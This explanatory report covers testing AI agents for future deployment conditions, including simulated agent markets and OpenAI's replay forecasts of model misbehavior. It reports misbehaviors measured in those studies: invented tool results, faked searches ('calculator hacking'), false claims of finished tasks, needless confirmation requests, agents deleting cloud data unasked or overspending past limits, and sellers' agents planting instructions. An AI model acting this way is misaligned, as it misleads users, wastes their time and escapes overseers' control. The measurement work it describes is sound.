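# Evaluating AI agents under deployment conditions that do not yet exist

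## What does it mean to test an agent under conditions that do not yet exist?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, calling tools and reacting to the results. Developers, companies and government institutes test agents before relying on them, and most of these tests use current websites, current software and conversations with people. Agents may later work with tools, counterparts and rules that are not yet in place. Researchers are therefore increasingly putting agents into simulated markets, societies and tool environments that stand in for such settings, and recording what the agents do.

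*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop: the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and starts again. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a web search or a card payment. The environment is whatever the agent acts on and gets responses from. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the word only for the world an agent meets in training or testing, as distinct from the software that runs the agent. A sandbox is an environment cut off from real systems and people, so that a mistaken payment moves no money. In an evaluation, someone gives the agent a task in an environment, logs its steps and scores them.

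### A shopping agent, now and later

Suppose someone asks a shopping agent for a laptop under $900 that they can return within a month. Today the agent mostly uses ordinary web pages designed for human customers. Some purchases instead go through a commerce protocol, a standard that lets an agent and a shop's computers settle a purchase directly. According to *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running tally by the fraud-prevention company Forter of orders at the merchants it serves, only 20% of agents' orders in the week of November 23, 2026 went through such a protocol. Agents' orders at those merchants had grown sixteenfold in 90 days, but from a tiny base. Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), a Chinese article on American Black Friday spending, puts agents' share of online transactions at 0.4%.

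*Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a typical present-day test of such agents. Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. On 57% of the trips, the agent bought or suggested something that suited the shopper. Many agents misread preferences or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work for games.

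The 57% result applies to shops as they are today. The same agent may later meet a seller's agent, which can answer questions, bargain, flatter, or plant instructions in its product descriptions. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents already work on both sides of online markets, as shoppers and as customer support, but that their designers assume a person on the other side. It calls a market where these agents deal with each other a two-sided agentic market. Such a market could serve buyers better, because an agent can easily ask a shop about configurations it is willing to sell but doesn't list. Parts of this market already exist. When a shopper picks a Walmart item inside Google's Gemini assistant, Walmart's own agent takes over the basket (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door*, 2026).

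### What can change

A deployment condition is a feature of the setting in which an agent works. The five kinds that matter here are the agent's tools, the other parties, the institutions around them, human oversight, and how long the agent runs.

New tools give an agent new affordances, which are things the environment lets it do. Wahba reports that in November 2026 OpenAI introduced a "Wallet" that lets agents pay within limits the customer sets. Later agents might hold a standing budget, dispute a refund or hire other agents. Shopping benchmarks rarely test such abilities. *AgenticShop* (2026), itself a benchmark, reports that earlier ones cover only finding products or navigating within predefined platforms. Every task in *EComAgentBench* (2026) ends with one recommended product, so it doesn't test baskets of several items or support after the sale. An agent could get a perfect score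 on it and still misuse a refund tool.

Most benchmarks fix the behavior of the other parties the agent deals with. De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Get In, Decide, Prove* that shopping benchmarks generally fix the tasks and vary the agent. *EComAgentBench* has a scripted user who reveals a hidden requirement only when the agent asks a matching question. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where the agent runs a shop, a fixed program sets every supplier's prices and concessions, and a language model only puts those decisions into words. This is useful because when the counterpart behaves identically in every run, evaluators can attribute a failure to the agent. But a scripted supplier never learns that the agent accepts the first offer, so it never exploits this.

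Institutions, meaning the rules about who may trade, what counts as authorization and who bears a loss, are already changing. Amazon blocks outside agents while QVC lets them complete purchases, according to PYMNTS. Google's payment protocol attaches a cryptographic signature to what the customer authorized, although de Valois-Franklin and colleagues note that a signed basket may still not match what the customer requested. In August 2026 a US appeals court threw out a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent. A benchmark usually assumes a single set of rules, under which the shop lets the agent in. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues sent automated visitors that identified themselves to 555 real merchant sites, and the visitors could not read the home page at 105 of them.

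Oversight may change simply because agents take more actions. A person can check one laptop order before paying, but a company whose agents place thousands of orders an hour cannot check each one. According to Reid and colleagues, reviewers who try tend to over-trust the system, tire of approval requests and start approving by reflex. A test that scores only the agent misses these failures. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) list alternatives to constant human review, such as automated reviewers or software that blocks forbidden actions, and consider their combinations untested over long periods.

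Akkil and colleagues' strongest criticism of current practice is that tests are too short. Most agent evaluations, they write, "look like exams", with a discrete task and a score within minutes or hours, whereas a deployed agent may run for months while its memory fills up and small biases compound. Short tests can also understate ability. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study of cybersecurity tests in which scores kept rising as agents used more tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), up to 50 million. Longer tests now exist. *E-Commerce Bench* covers a simulated year, and Akkil and colleagues ran populations of ten agents for 15 days, with more than 120 tools. However, *E-Commerce Bench* fixes its demand model and bargaining rules in advance, so the market itself does not evolve during the simulated year.

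These conditions would probably arrive together. A market full of agents is likely to have payment tools, new rules and less human checking as well as sellers' agents.

### The rate under a condition and the overall rate

Say the behavior of concern is an incident in which the agent pays for something its customer did not authorize. Its rate under a condition c is

$$R(\text{agent}, c) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{behavior} \mid \text{agent}, \text{environment})\big]$$

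where the average runs over environments drawn from those that c allows. The inner part, P, refers to one particular environment: these sellers, these prices, this rulebook. Language models vary from run to run, so P is the share of repeated runs in which the incident would occur. The condition "a market full of sellers' agents" covers a great many environments, some with honest sellers and some with crooks, and E averages across them. An average needs weights. For a market that does not exist, somebody has to choose them, and two careful evaluators can report different values of R for the same agent because one of them expected more crooks.

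R can change with an agent's surroundings even when the agent stays the same. In the study by Akkil and colleagues, agents running on the model Grok 4.1 Fast broke explicit rules in 4.6% of their actions when every agent in the world ran on that model, and in 0.4% when they shared the world with agents from several vendors. These figures come from one representative run per world, so they illustrate that such a change is possible but are weaker evidence of its size. They also show that a new condition can lower the rate of rule-breaking.

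To get the overall rate, weight each condition by the share of tasks that take place under it:

$$\text{overall rate} = \sum_c P(c) \times R(\text{agent}, c)$$

Each task must fall under exactly one condition. In an invented example, a shopping agent causes 2 incidents per 100,000 tasks on today's websites and 50 per 100,000 in a market full of agents.

| Share of tasks in the agent-filled market | Calculation | Overall incidents per 100,000 tasks |
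|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 × 2 + 0.0 × 50 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 | 6.8 |
| 50% | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 50 | 26 |

The figure of 50 is a conditional finding about what the agent does if it works in such a market. The 10% and the 50% are forecasts about the world, and they depend on retailers, courts, customers and prices. A simulation can produce the conditional finding but can't help with the forecasts. The overall figures of 6.8 and 26 each depend on both the finding and a forecast, so an error in either makes them wrong.

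Keeping the two apart makes it easier to see what people disagree about. Huxiu's article argues that shopping agents will not rebuild the trading system, whereas Wahba reports that large retailers have spent the year preparing their websites for agents because they expect shoppers to rely on agents soon. The two sides disagree about P(c), but both could accept the 50. Someone else might be sure that agent-filled markets are coming and still reject the 50 because they found the simulated sellers unconvincing. The conditional finding can also matter when the new market handles only a small share of tasks. At 10% of tasks, that market accounts for 5 of the 6.8 incidents.

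P(c) is the share of the agent's own tasks in which it faces other agents. The 0.4% figure is the share of all online transactions that agents place, so it should not be used as P(c), which might be much higher or lower.

The forecast may itself be uncertain. If the market is equally likely to never appear or to take 20% of tasks, the expected overall rate is again 6.8. But the actual rate would be either 2 or 11.6, which a company setting aside money for refunds would want to know.

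### Why more data from today cannot fill the gap

A company with a hundred million logged tasks could estimate the 2 very precisely, but it still could not work out the missing rate, the 50, because none of those tasks took place in an agent-filled market.

Statisticians call this a failure of overlap. It arises in off-policy evaluation, which uses the records of an old decision rule to estimate how a new one would perform. *DOLCE* (2025) states that records with no cases of the relevant kind contain no information about the outcomes of those cases. The same applies when a whole setting is missing from the records. Replay, which reruns recorded tasks with a new model, also has this limit.

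Adding an assumption still allows a weaker conclusion. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) assumes that outcomes change no faster than some limit L as circumstances move away from the recorded ones, and derives upper and lower bounds instead of an estimate. Under the same assumption, the shopping agent's rate per 100,000 tasks is at most 2 + L × d, where d is the distance between the new market and today's websites. Nobody has measured L or d for a market that does not exist, so the bound depends almost entirely on assumed values.

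Real data begin to help once the condition exists on a small scale, but they accumulate slowly. At 50 incidents per 100,000 tasks, the new market produces an average of one incident per 2,000 tasks. If only one in a thousand of the company's tasks takes place there, it must run about two million tasks across all markets for each incident it can study. A simulation can run 2,000 new-market tasks directly.

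The usefulness of simulated runs depends on two kinds of validity. A test has internal validity when the factor the evaluator varied caused the observed result. It has external validity when the result also holds in the real setting.

Experimental control often conflicts with realism. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) explains that if live search results change between runs, an evaluator cannot simply blame the model for a wrong answer. Comparisons between models therefore need fixed or matched conditions. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) uses matched pairs of tasks that share an objective, where one version breaks an assumption the agent's strategy had relied on. This isolates the cause well, but the paper does not extend its results to several changes at once or to open-ended deployment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials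 in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists short artificial tasks and unfamiliar deployment contexts among the threats to external validity, and advises reading a single study as evidence about one specific configuration. Generalizing to a future market is harder still, because there is no real setting yet to compare with.

### Why test early at all

An evaluator could reasonably propose waiting until the market exists and measuring it then. Waiting would also avoid testing today's agents for a world in which different agents will operate. The case against waiting is that some mistakes are hard to undo and that rules become harder to change over time.

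In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorizes its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, and the agent starts negotiating with sellers' agents. After a day or so, the company realizes it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit in its own system. The agent, which checked its authority only once at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. By then another firm is relying on the order, perhaps shipping goods or committing subcontractors, and the buyer can only turn to the marketplace's dispute process. In a sandbox, the same error would waste some computing time. With groups of agents, there may also be little time to correct mistakes. Akkil and colleagues worry that the agents' behavior could drift irreversibly before an operator steps in.

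Reid and colleagues suggest two simple remedies for the purchasing error. The agent confirms its authority just before committing, and the marketplace gives both sides a cooling-off period. Before trading starts, a marketplace can add both by editing its rules and some code. Once thousands of firms have built software around instant, binding deals, each has to change its software, and those that profit from speed will object. Researchers can compare rules before then in a simulated market, like the one Bansal and colleagues built to study agents' behavior safely and inform the design of such markets. Four-fifths of agents' orders in Forter's network still bypass the commerce protocols, so changing those protocols now would disturb comparatively few purchases.

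## How well do records of current use predict behavior after release?

A developer with a new model can usually replay many past conversations that people had with the old one. If people keep asking for similar things, the share of replayed answers that go wrong should be close to the share that go wrong after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this idea at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They called the method Deployment Simulation and compared its forecasts with what later happened in ChatGPT.

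### From old conversations to a forecast

The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each message, they keep the conversation up to and including that message, called the prefix. The candidate model, which is awaiting release, then writes the next response. If someone asked GPT-5.2 for train times and then for the price of a season ticket, the prefix ends with the ticket question, and GPT-5.4 answers it instead.

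An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehavior that are not yet on the researchers' list, and the researchers add the relevant ones. For each kind, they give a language model, called a grader, written instructions for recognizing it, and they keep those instructions the same before and after release. The forecast for each kind is the share of simulated responses that its grader flags. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates with the forecasts.

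In their notation, X → Y means that model X answers prefixes taken from conversations with model Y. For a misbehavior c, the method relies on the approximation

$$r_c(X \to Y) \approx r_c(X)$$

where the left side is the simulated rate and the right side is the real rate once X is in use. The simulation covers one response per prefix, so it leaves out how users react to the new model. The researchers tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

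The test used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. The results therefore cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic. Of the 20 misbehaviors, 11 are kinds of harmful output, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished a task.

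The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until April 21, so they made the revised forecasts without knowing the outcome, although the model was already public.

### What the forecasts got right

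Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which use real prompts that earlier models had answered badly. The comparison covers only disallowed content, because the older tests don't cover other misbehaviors. In 13 cases, a misbehavior's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories of misbehavior, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes at least that large.

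The gap between 92% and 54% is partly due to one category. Three of the six misses by the Challenging Prompts concern extremist content, where none of the four models gave an unsafe answer to the test prompts, so the test could not indicate a direction. Without those three cases, the simulation still does better, with 9 of 10 correct against 7 of 10, but ten cases are few. Replay does have the real advantage that it can detect changes in a behavior even when the existing test prompts no longer produce failures.

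Forecast and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 category-model pairs. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For a real rate of 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

The correlation between forecast and real rates is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because some misbehaviors are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. Even a crude forecast will therefore rank them roughly correctly. Across the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 between the forecasts and the real rates, while using GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

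### Where the forecasts failed

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's incident rates more accurately than assuming the previous model's observed rates would stay the same. The data did not support it. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score measures how unlikely the observed number of incidents would be if the forecast were true, so a few large errors in common categories can outweigh many small improvements.

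The following rates for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 responses, show three of the simulation's successes and three of its failures.

| Misbehavior | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
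| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the registered analysis, the simulation had a better average score than the no-change assumption, but the difference was not significant. The researchers then found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. Correcting that number gave the no-change assumption the better score, so the data can't show that either forecast is better. The researchers also corrected a mistake that had weakened the Challenging Prompts. This reduced the simulation's advantage over those tests from 8 of 9 categories to 6, and they no longer count it as a confirmed prediction.

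This is partly because the simulation consistently underestimated harassment. It predicted 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, whose real rate was 56.0, and was too low again for GPT-5.4. When the real rate barely changes, as it did here, the previous model's rate is bound to be a better predictor than a forecast with a consistent error. The simulation beat the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least 1.5×, and in 3 of the other 9.

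Williams and colleagues emphasize the categories that changed, since these matter most for a decision to release. But nobody knows before release which categories will change, so a developer can only go by the size of the predicted change. In eight categories, the published forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them and in the opposite direction in the other three, which are the failures in the table.

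The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast implied that the rate would fall by about 85%, but it more than tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast. A developer who trusted the forecast would have considered the problem nearly solved. The authors accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

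The same behavior is also the main evidence that replay can find new problems. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' audit later found it in a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment. They know of no other significant new misbehavior in ChatGPT during the period, so this evidence covers only one behavior, which was fairly common.

For GPT-5.4, an audit of 700,000 sampled real conversations found no new misbehavior. The team assumed that the audit would catch any behavior that appeared at least ten times. A behavior with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times in a sample of this size, and the probability that it would appear fewer than ten times is only 0.5%. If that assumption holds, the team can be fairly confident that no new misbehavior exceeded that rate, but the audit could easily have missed a rarer one.

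### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations have changed since the old model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate these, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on prefixes from GPT-5.4's own deployment. The ratio between forecast and real rate then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

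In the first factor on the right, the numerator and denominator use the same model and simulated environment and differ only in their prefixes. In the second, they use the same model and source of conversations and differ only in whether the environment is simulated or real. Errors from the two factors can cancel. If old prefixes double the rate and a poor simulated environment halves it, the forecast is exactly right despite both errors.

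The environment caused most of the largest errors. The authors calculate that with a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment alone must therefore account for an error of at least eightfold.

The researchers suspect the main cause was that their simulation sent prompts to the model through different software from the software that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search today returns different pages from the same search in December.

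This is encouraging for replay, since engineers can improve an environment more easily than they can foresee what users will ask. But the small prefix error comes from comparing successive models in the same chat product, a few months apart. It would probably be larger after a major change to the product.

Even without such a change, traffic drifts. For the typical category, the rate of misbehavior varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, but the most changeable categories varied more between models. OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during these periods, so users were not the only cause. The authors sampled prefixes from each entire deployment and now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

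### Replay without private records

Only the developer has the records this method needs. To see how well an outsider could predict behavior, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats released. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answered the last message in 100,000 of these conversations.

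Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's own recent data. They were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The loss of accuracy is surprisingly small, given that the WildChat conversations were up to three years old and with much weaker models. This suggests that what people ask a chatbot changes slowly enough for old requests to remain useful.

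Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full written reasoning, because developers keep it private. Hiding this reasoning raised the average error from 2.5× to 3.1× for the misbehaviors that the graders judge partly from it, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.115).

It is unclear how well these results carry over to other companies' models. WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's models, so it may predict the behavior of later OpenAI models unusually well. The authors ask other laboratories to run the same comparison on their own data. They also caution that WildChat contains only chats, so it offers no evidence about how well public data on agents would predict behavior.

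### Replaying the work of agents

OpenAI has since used replay in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) still describes the method as experimental and warns of biases that are sometimes significant. OpenAI also replayed the work of coding agents used by its own employees. These agents edit files and call outside services, and an unreleased model doing this on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had a second language model imitate the tools' responses.

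By July, OpenAI had changed how it reads the results. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that any bias common to both cancels out. OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations and compared the results with the real rates, which measures the simulated environment's error before the new model is released. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior such as deception. Some of the errors for misaligned behavior were too large to be due to chance.

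For coding agents, the July simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI monitored employees' actual use of the model, it found an increase of similar size. This is the best evidence so far that replay works for agents, but the simulation was not purely a forecast, because some of the prefixes came from employees' work with an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

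A forecast is useful only if someone checks it. OpenAI did not score its ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. It promised to prioritize such checks. To make them possible, a developer evidently has to freeze the graders and also keep the old simulation, or at least be able to rerun it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports another replay of agents' work. Across 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 serious cases for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. However, the sample contains only past tasks whose conversation and files OpenAI could recover. The company also treats the result as a signal about risk inside OpenAI, not as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, who give agents different work.

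### Where replay stops

One limit of records of current use is that they can miss rare behaviors. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Developers can measure rare failures better by oversampling risky conversations and then giving each one less weight in the final estimate.

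Forecasting from records of current use doesn't work when an agent gains a new ability to act. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the forecasts would hold up if a model suddenly gained such abilities. For example, the next version of a shopping agent might be able to dispute a charge with the customer's card company and get the money back. The developer has ten million recorded tasks from the current version, but none of them involves this tool.

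Some of those tasks come close to involving a dispute. For example, a customer complains that a laptop arrived broken and the seller won't answer, and the old agent suggests calling the bank. If the new model gets the same conversation and tools, it too can only give advice, so it will file no disputes however many such tasks the developer replays.

Reweighting means counting some recorded conversations more heavily to match the expected future mix. Each conversation h gets the weight

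$$w(h) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(h)}{p_{\text{old}}(h)}$$

where p is the share of such conversations after and before the release. If complaints about broken goods make up 1% of the records and the developer expects 3%, each complaint counts three times. But consider a task in the middle of a dispute, where the seller has sent the card company a photo of an intact laptop and the agent must decide whether to withdraw the claim. Such tasks make up 0% of the records, so the formula would require dividing by zero. Counting the complaints more heavily gives the developer a better estimate of how the new model handles complaints, which is a different thing.

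The developer can also add the dispute tool to the old conversations. This is worth doing because it would show, for example, whether the new model opens a dispute when a customer only complains about slow delivery. But once the model opens a dispute, the records contain no reply from the card company, so somebody has to invent one.

The earlier customers also didn't know about the tool. After the release, some people will ask for refunds on laptops they intend to keep, and sellers may answer complaints differently because they expect a dispute. The new model may also behave in ways the old one did not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built to work for very long periods failed during internal use in ways that existing pre-release tests had missed.

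A replay forecast gives no warning of any of this, because its margin of error reflects only how many old conversations the developer replays.

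## How do evaluators choose which future conditions to simulate?

Where the records don't cover the shopping agent's future market, evaluators have to decide what it contains. Almost any feature of that market could differ from today's, and each simulated version takes time and computing power, so evaluators need reasons for testing some conditions before others.

### Where candidate conditions come from

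The easiest conditions to simulate are protocols that companies have published but few shops use. A payment protocol specifies which messages the agent and the shop exchange and what the customer has to sign, so an evaluator can build it without guessing. A protocol for messages between agents likewise fixes the format of an offer. But an evaluator can't learn from either protocol whether sellers' agents will make honest offers or whether shops will adopt it.

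If a draft law would change the rules for agents, its exact wording gives evaluators a good reason to test agents under it. For example, a draft might give customers a day to cancel any purchase an agent makes. Legislators may still amend or drop the draft, and its text doesn't determine how strictly it will be enforced, so evaluators should also test agents under the existing rule and under weak enforcement of the new one.

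Evaluators can use companies' product plans to predict which tools agents may get soon. OpenAI's Wallet already lets agents pay within set limits, and letting them dispute charges too would be a small extension. However, companies sometimes cancel products, and their announcements describe a tool's intended uses, which may differ from how people actually use it.

Measured trends help evaluators set a realistic starting value but don't show where growth will stop. Orders placed by agents at Forter's merchants grew sixteenfold in 90 days. If agents' 0.4% share of online transactions grew at that pace, it would pass 100% within six months.

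Expert scenarios can describe how several changes might happen together and why, which a trend line cannot do. An expert might suggest that fast-trading agents will push shops to abolish cooling-off periods. Such a scenario is a useful hypothesis, but each vivid detail makes it less likely that the whole scenario will come true.

Any of these sources can justify putting a condition on the list, but none of them gives P(c), the share of the agent's tasks that will take place under that condition.

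### Exploration instead of prediction

In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (1992), a RAND note for the US Army, Bankes explains how simulations can be useful without predicting anything. Engineers can trust a digital wind tunnel because they can check its predictions by experiment, but nobody can check a combat model by repeating a world war. Bankes argues that when such checks are impossible, a run is an experiment on the model, and its result has the form "if we assume X, then Y follows computationally". Analysts should therefore run many plausible models and look for conclusions that hold in all of them, which Bankes calls exploratory modeling. A journal version, *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, appeared in 1993.

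Bankes also warns against building one enormous simulation. When people can't check a model against reality, they tend to judge it by how much it includes, but "no amount of detail can provide validation, only the illusion of realism". The alternative is to start with small models and add detail only where it turns out to matter. An evaluator could first test the shopping agent against scripted sellers, which take little compute, and use sellers run by language models only under the conditions that look important. This first pass could miss failures that occur only when sellers adapt to the agent.

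In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) turned exploration into a method for choosing policies, called robust decision making. They designed it for deep uncertainty, where the people involved don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how probable the outcomes are or how to value them. They recommend using hundreds to millions of scenarios, since any small number of stories about the future is "bound to be wrong". The aim is to find a strategy that does reasonably well across these scenarios compared with the alternatives, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

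They measure this partly by regret, the gap between a strategy's result and the best result available in the same future. In the following invented example, a company chooses how closely to supervise its shopping agent. Costs are in thousands of dollars a month and cover staff and refunds.

| Policy | Cost if all tasks are on today's websites | Cost if all tasks are in an agent-filled market | Largest regret |
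|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 1 | 60 | 48 |
| Approval above $200 | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Approval of every purchase | 20 | 12 | 19 |

Approval above $200 is not the cheapest policy in either column, but it is close to the cheapest in both. If costs scale with the share of tasks in each market, it is the cheapest overall whenever the new market takes between about 8% and 83% of tasks. People who disagree about whether that share will be 20% or 60% can therefore agree on the policy. The second column of costs has to come from a simulation, and an error there would change both limits.

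Researchers who simulate human societies with language models take a similar view of what their results can support. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that prediction should not be the main goal, because supposed predictions often just reproduce known patterns. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) argues that current methods do not support precise forecasts, such as election results. It accepts exploratory use if the qualitative pattern persists across repeated runs, reworded prompts and different language models, and if the work produces a claim that can be tested outside the simulation. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) makes a related demand in its title.

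These criticisms are mostly about language models that stand in for people. They apply less to a test of a shopping agent, where the agent is the real product and the sellers' agents would be language models in reality too, but they still apply to any simulated customers, shop managers and regulators. The requirement to try different models also needs adapting, because a finding about one shopping agent doesn't have to hold for its competitors. It should still hold when a different model plays the sellers.

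### Severe but plausible: bank stress tests

Bank regulators have long tested how institutions would cope with certain events without predicting that those events will happen. Every year, the US Federal Reserve estimates how much capital large banks would have left after a hypothetical recession, and uses the results to help set their capital requirements. In its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, share prices fall by about 58% in three quarters, unemployment rises from 4.5% to 10%, and house prices fall by 30%. The document repeatedly states that the scenarios are not forecasts, and it gives no probability for the recession.

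The Federal Reserve keeps a scenario coherent by setting the path of unemployment first and then making other measures of economic activity consistent with it, because they typically move together in a downturn. For many of the variables, guides give a range for how bad conditions may get. In 2026, where the guides allowed a choice, the Federal Reserve generally chose values in or near the most severe third of the range. It also tends to make the scenario harsher when the economy is growing or asset prices have risen, so that the test does not amplify booms and slumps.

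Evaluators could design a severe market scenario for agents in much the same way. They might start with one main change, such as most sellers using agents, and then add conditions that fit it, such as quicker deals, fewer human checks and more attempts at manipulation. They should also keep the test hard after a year with few incidents, since few sellers may have tried to exploit the agent.

The judgment of what counts as plausible is much harder to carry over, because the Federal Reserve can look at past recessions, while evaluators have no past agent-filled markets to look at. Even with that history, a headline number doesn't determine how severe a scenario is. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared the 2025 and 2026 scenarios in June. Unemployment peaks at 10% in both, but GDP falls by 7.8% in the 2025 scenario and 4.6% in the 2026 scenario. Similarly, an evaluator who reports only that "most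 sellers use agents" leaves most of the test unspecified.

Public criticism can expose odd assumptions in scenarios. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 for changes that include seeking comment on its scenarios and models every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). If evaluators published every detail of a test for AI agents, however, a developer could train an agent to pass that exact test. Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing the conditions and their ranges while keeping the particular sellers and prices secret.

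### Testing conditions in combination

Suppose evaluators choose four conditions for the shopping agent, each with a present-day and a future level. The agent either pays for one approved basket or has a standing budget. It deals with ordinary web pages or with sellers' agents. Purchases have a cooling-off period or bind immediately. A person approves every order or checks one in a hundred. All combinations of these levels give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 environments. Because the agent's behavior varies between runs, the evaluators test it five times in each environment, for a total of 80 runs.

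Starting from today's conditions and changing one at a time takes only five environments and 25 runs, but it can miss risks that arise when two conditions combine. Suppose that the agent overspends in 42% of runs when it has a standing budget and also faces sellers' agents, and in 2% of runs otherwise. The sellers' agents talk it into spending extra money, which it can do only because it has the budget. Changing one condition at a time never puts the two together, so the true rate is 2% in all five environments and every change looks harmless. The full design includes four environments with both conditions. On average, it would produce about eight failures in those 20 runs and one in the other 60.

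Evaluators limited to 40 runs can use a half fraction, a carefully chosen half of the environments. One option is to keep the eight in which none, two or all four of the conditions are at their future level. Each condition is still at its future level in half of the runs, and two of the eight environments combine the budget with sellers' agents, so evaluators would probably find the failure with this design as well.

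The saving comes at the cost of some ambiguity. Suppose failures were instead common in the four environments where the budget or the sellers had changed, but not both. In this half fraction, those are also the four environments where the rules or the oversight had changed, but not both. The runs cannot show which pair is responsible. If x is −1 for a condition's present-day level and +1 for its future level, all eight environments satisfy

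$$x_{\text{budget}} \, x_{\text{sellers}} = x_{\text{rules}} \, x_{\text{oversight}}$$

An interaction is the extent to which one condition's effect depends on another, and analysts estimate it from the products in this equation. Because the two products are always equal, analysts can estimate only the sum of the two interactions. The same is true of budget–rules and sellers–oversight, and of budget–oversight and sellers–rules. Running the other eight environments separates the interactions in each pair, but brings the total back to 80 runs.

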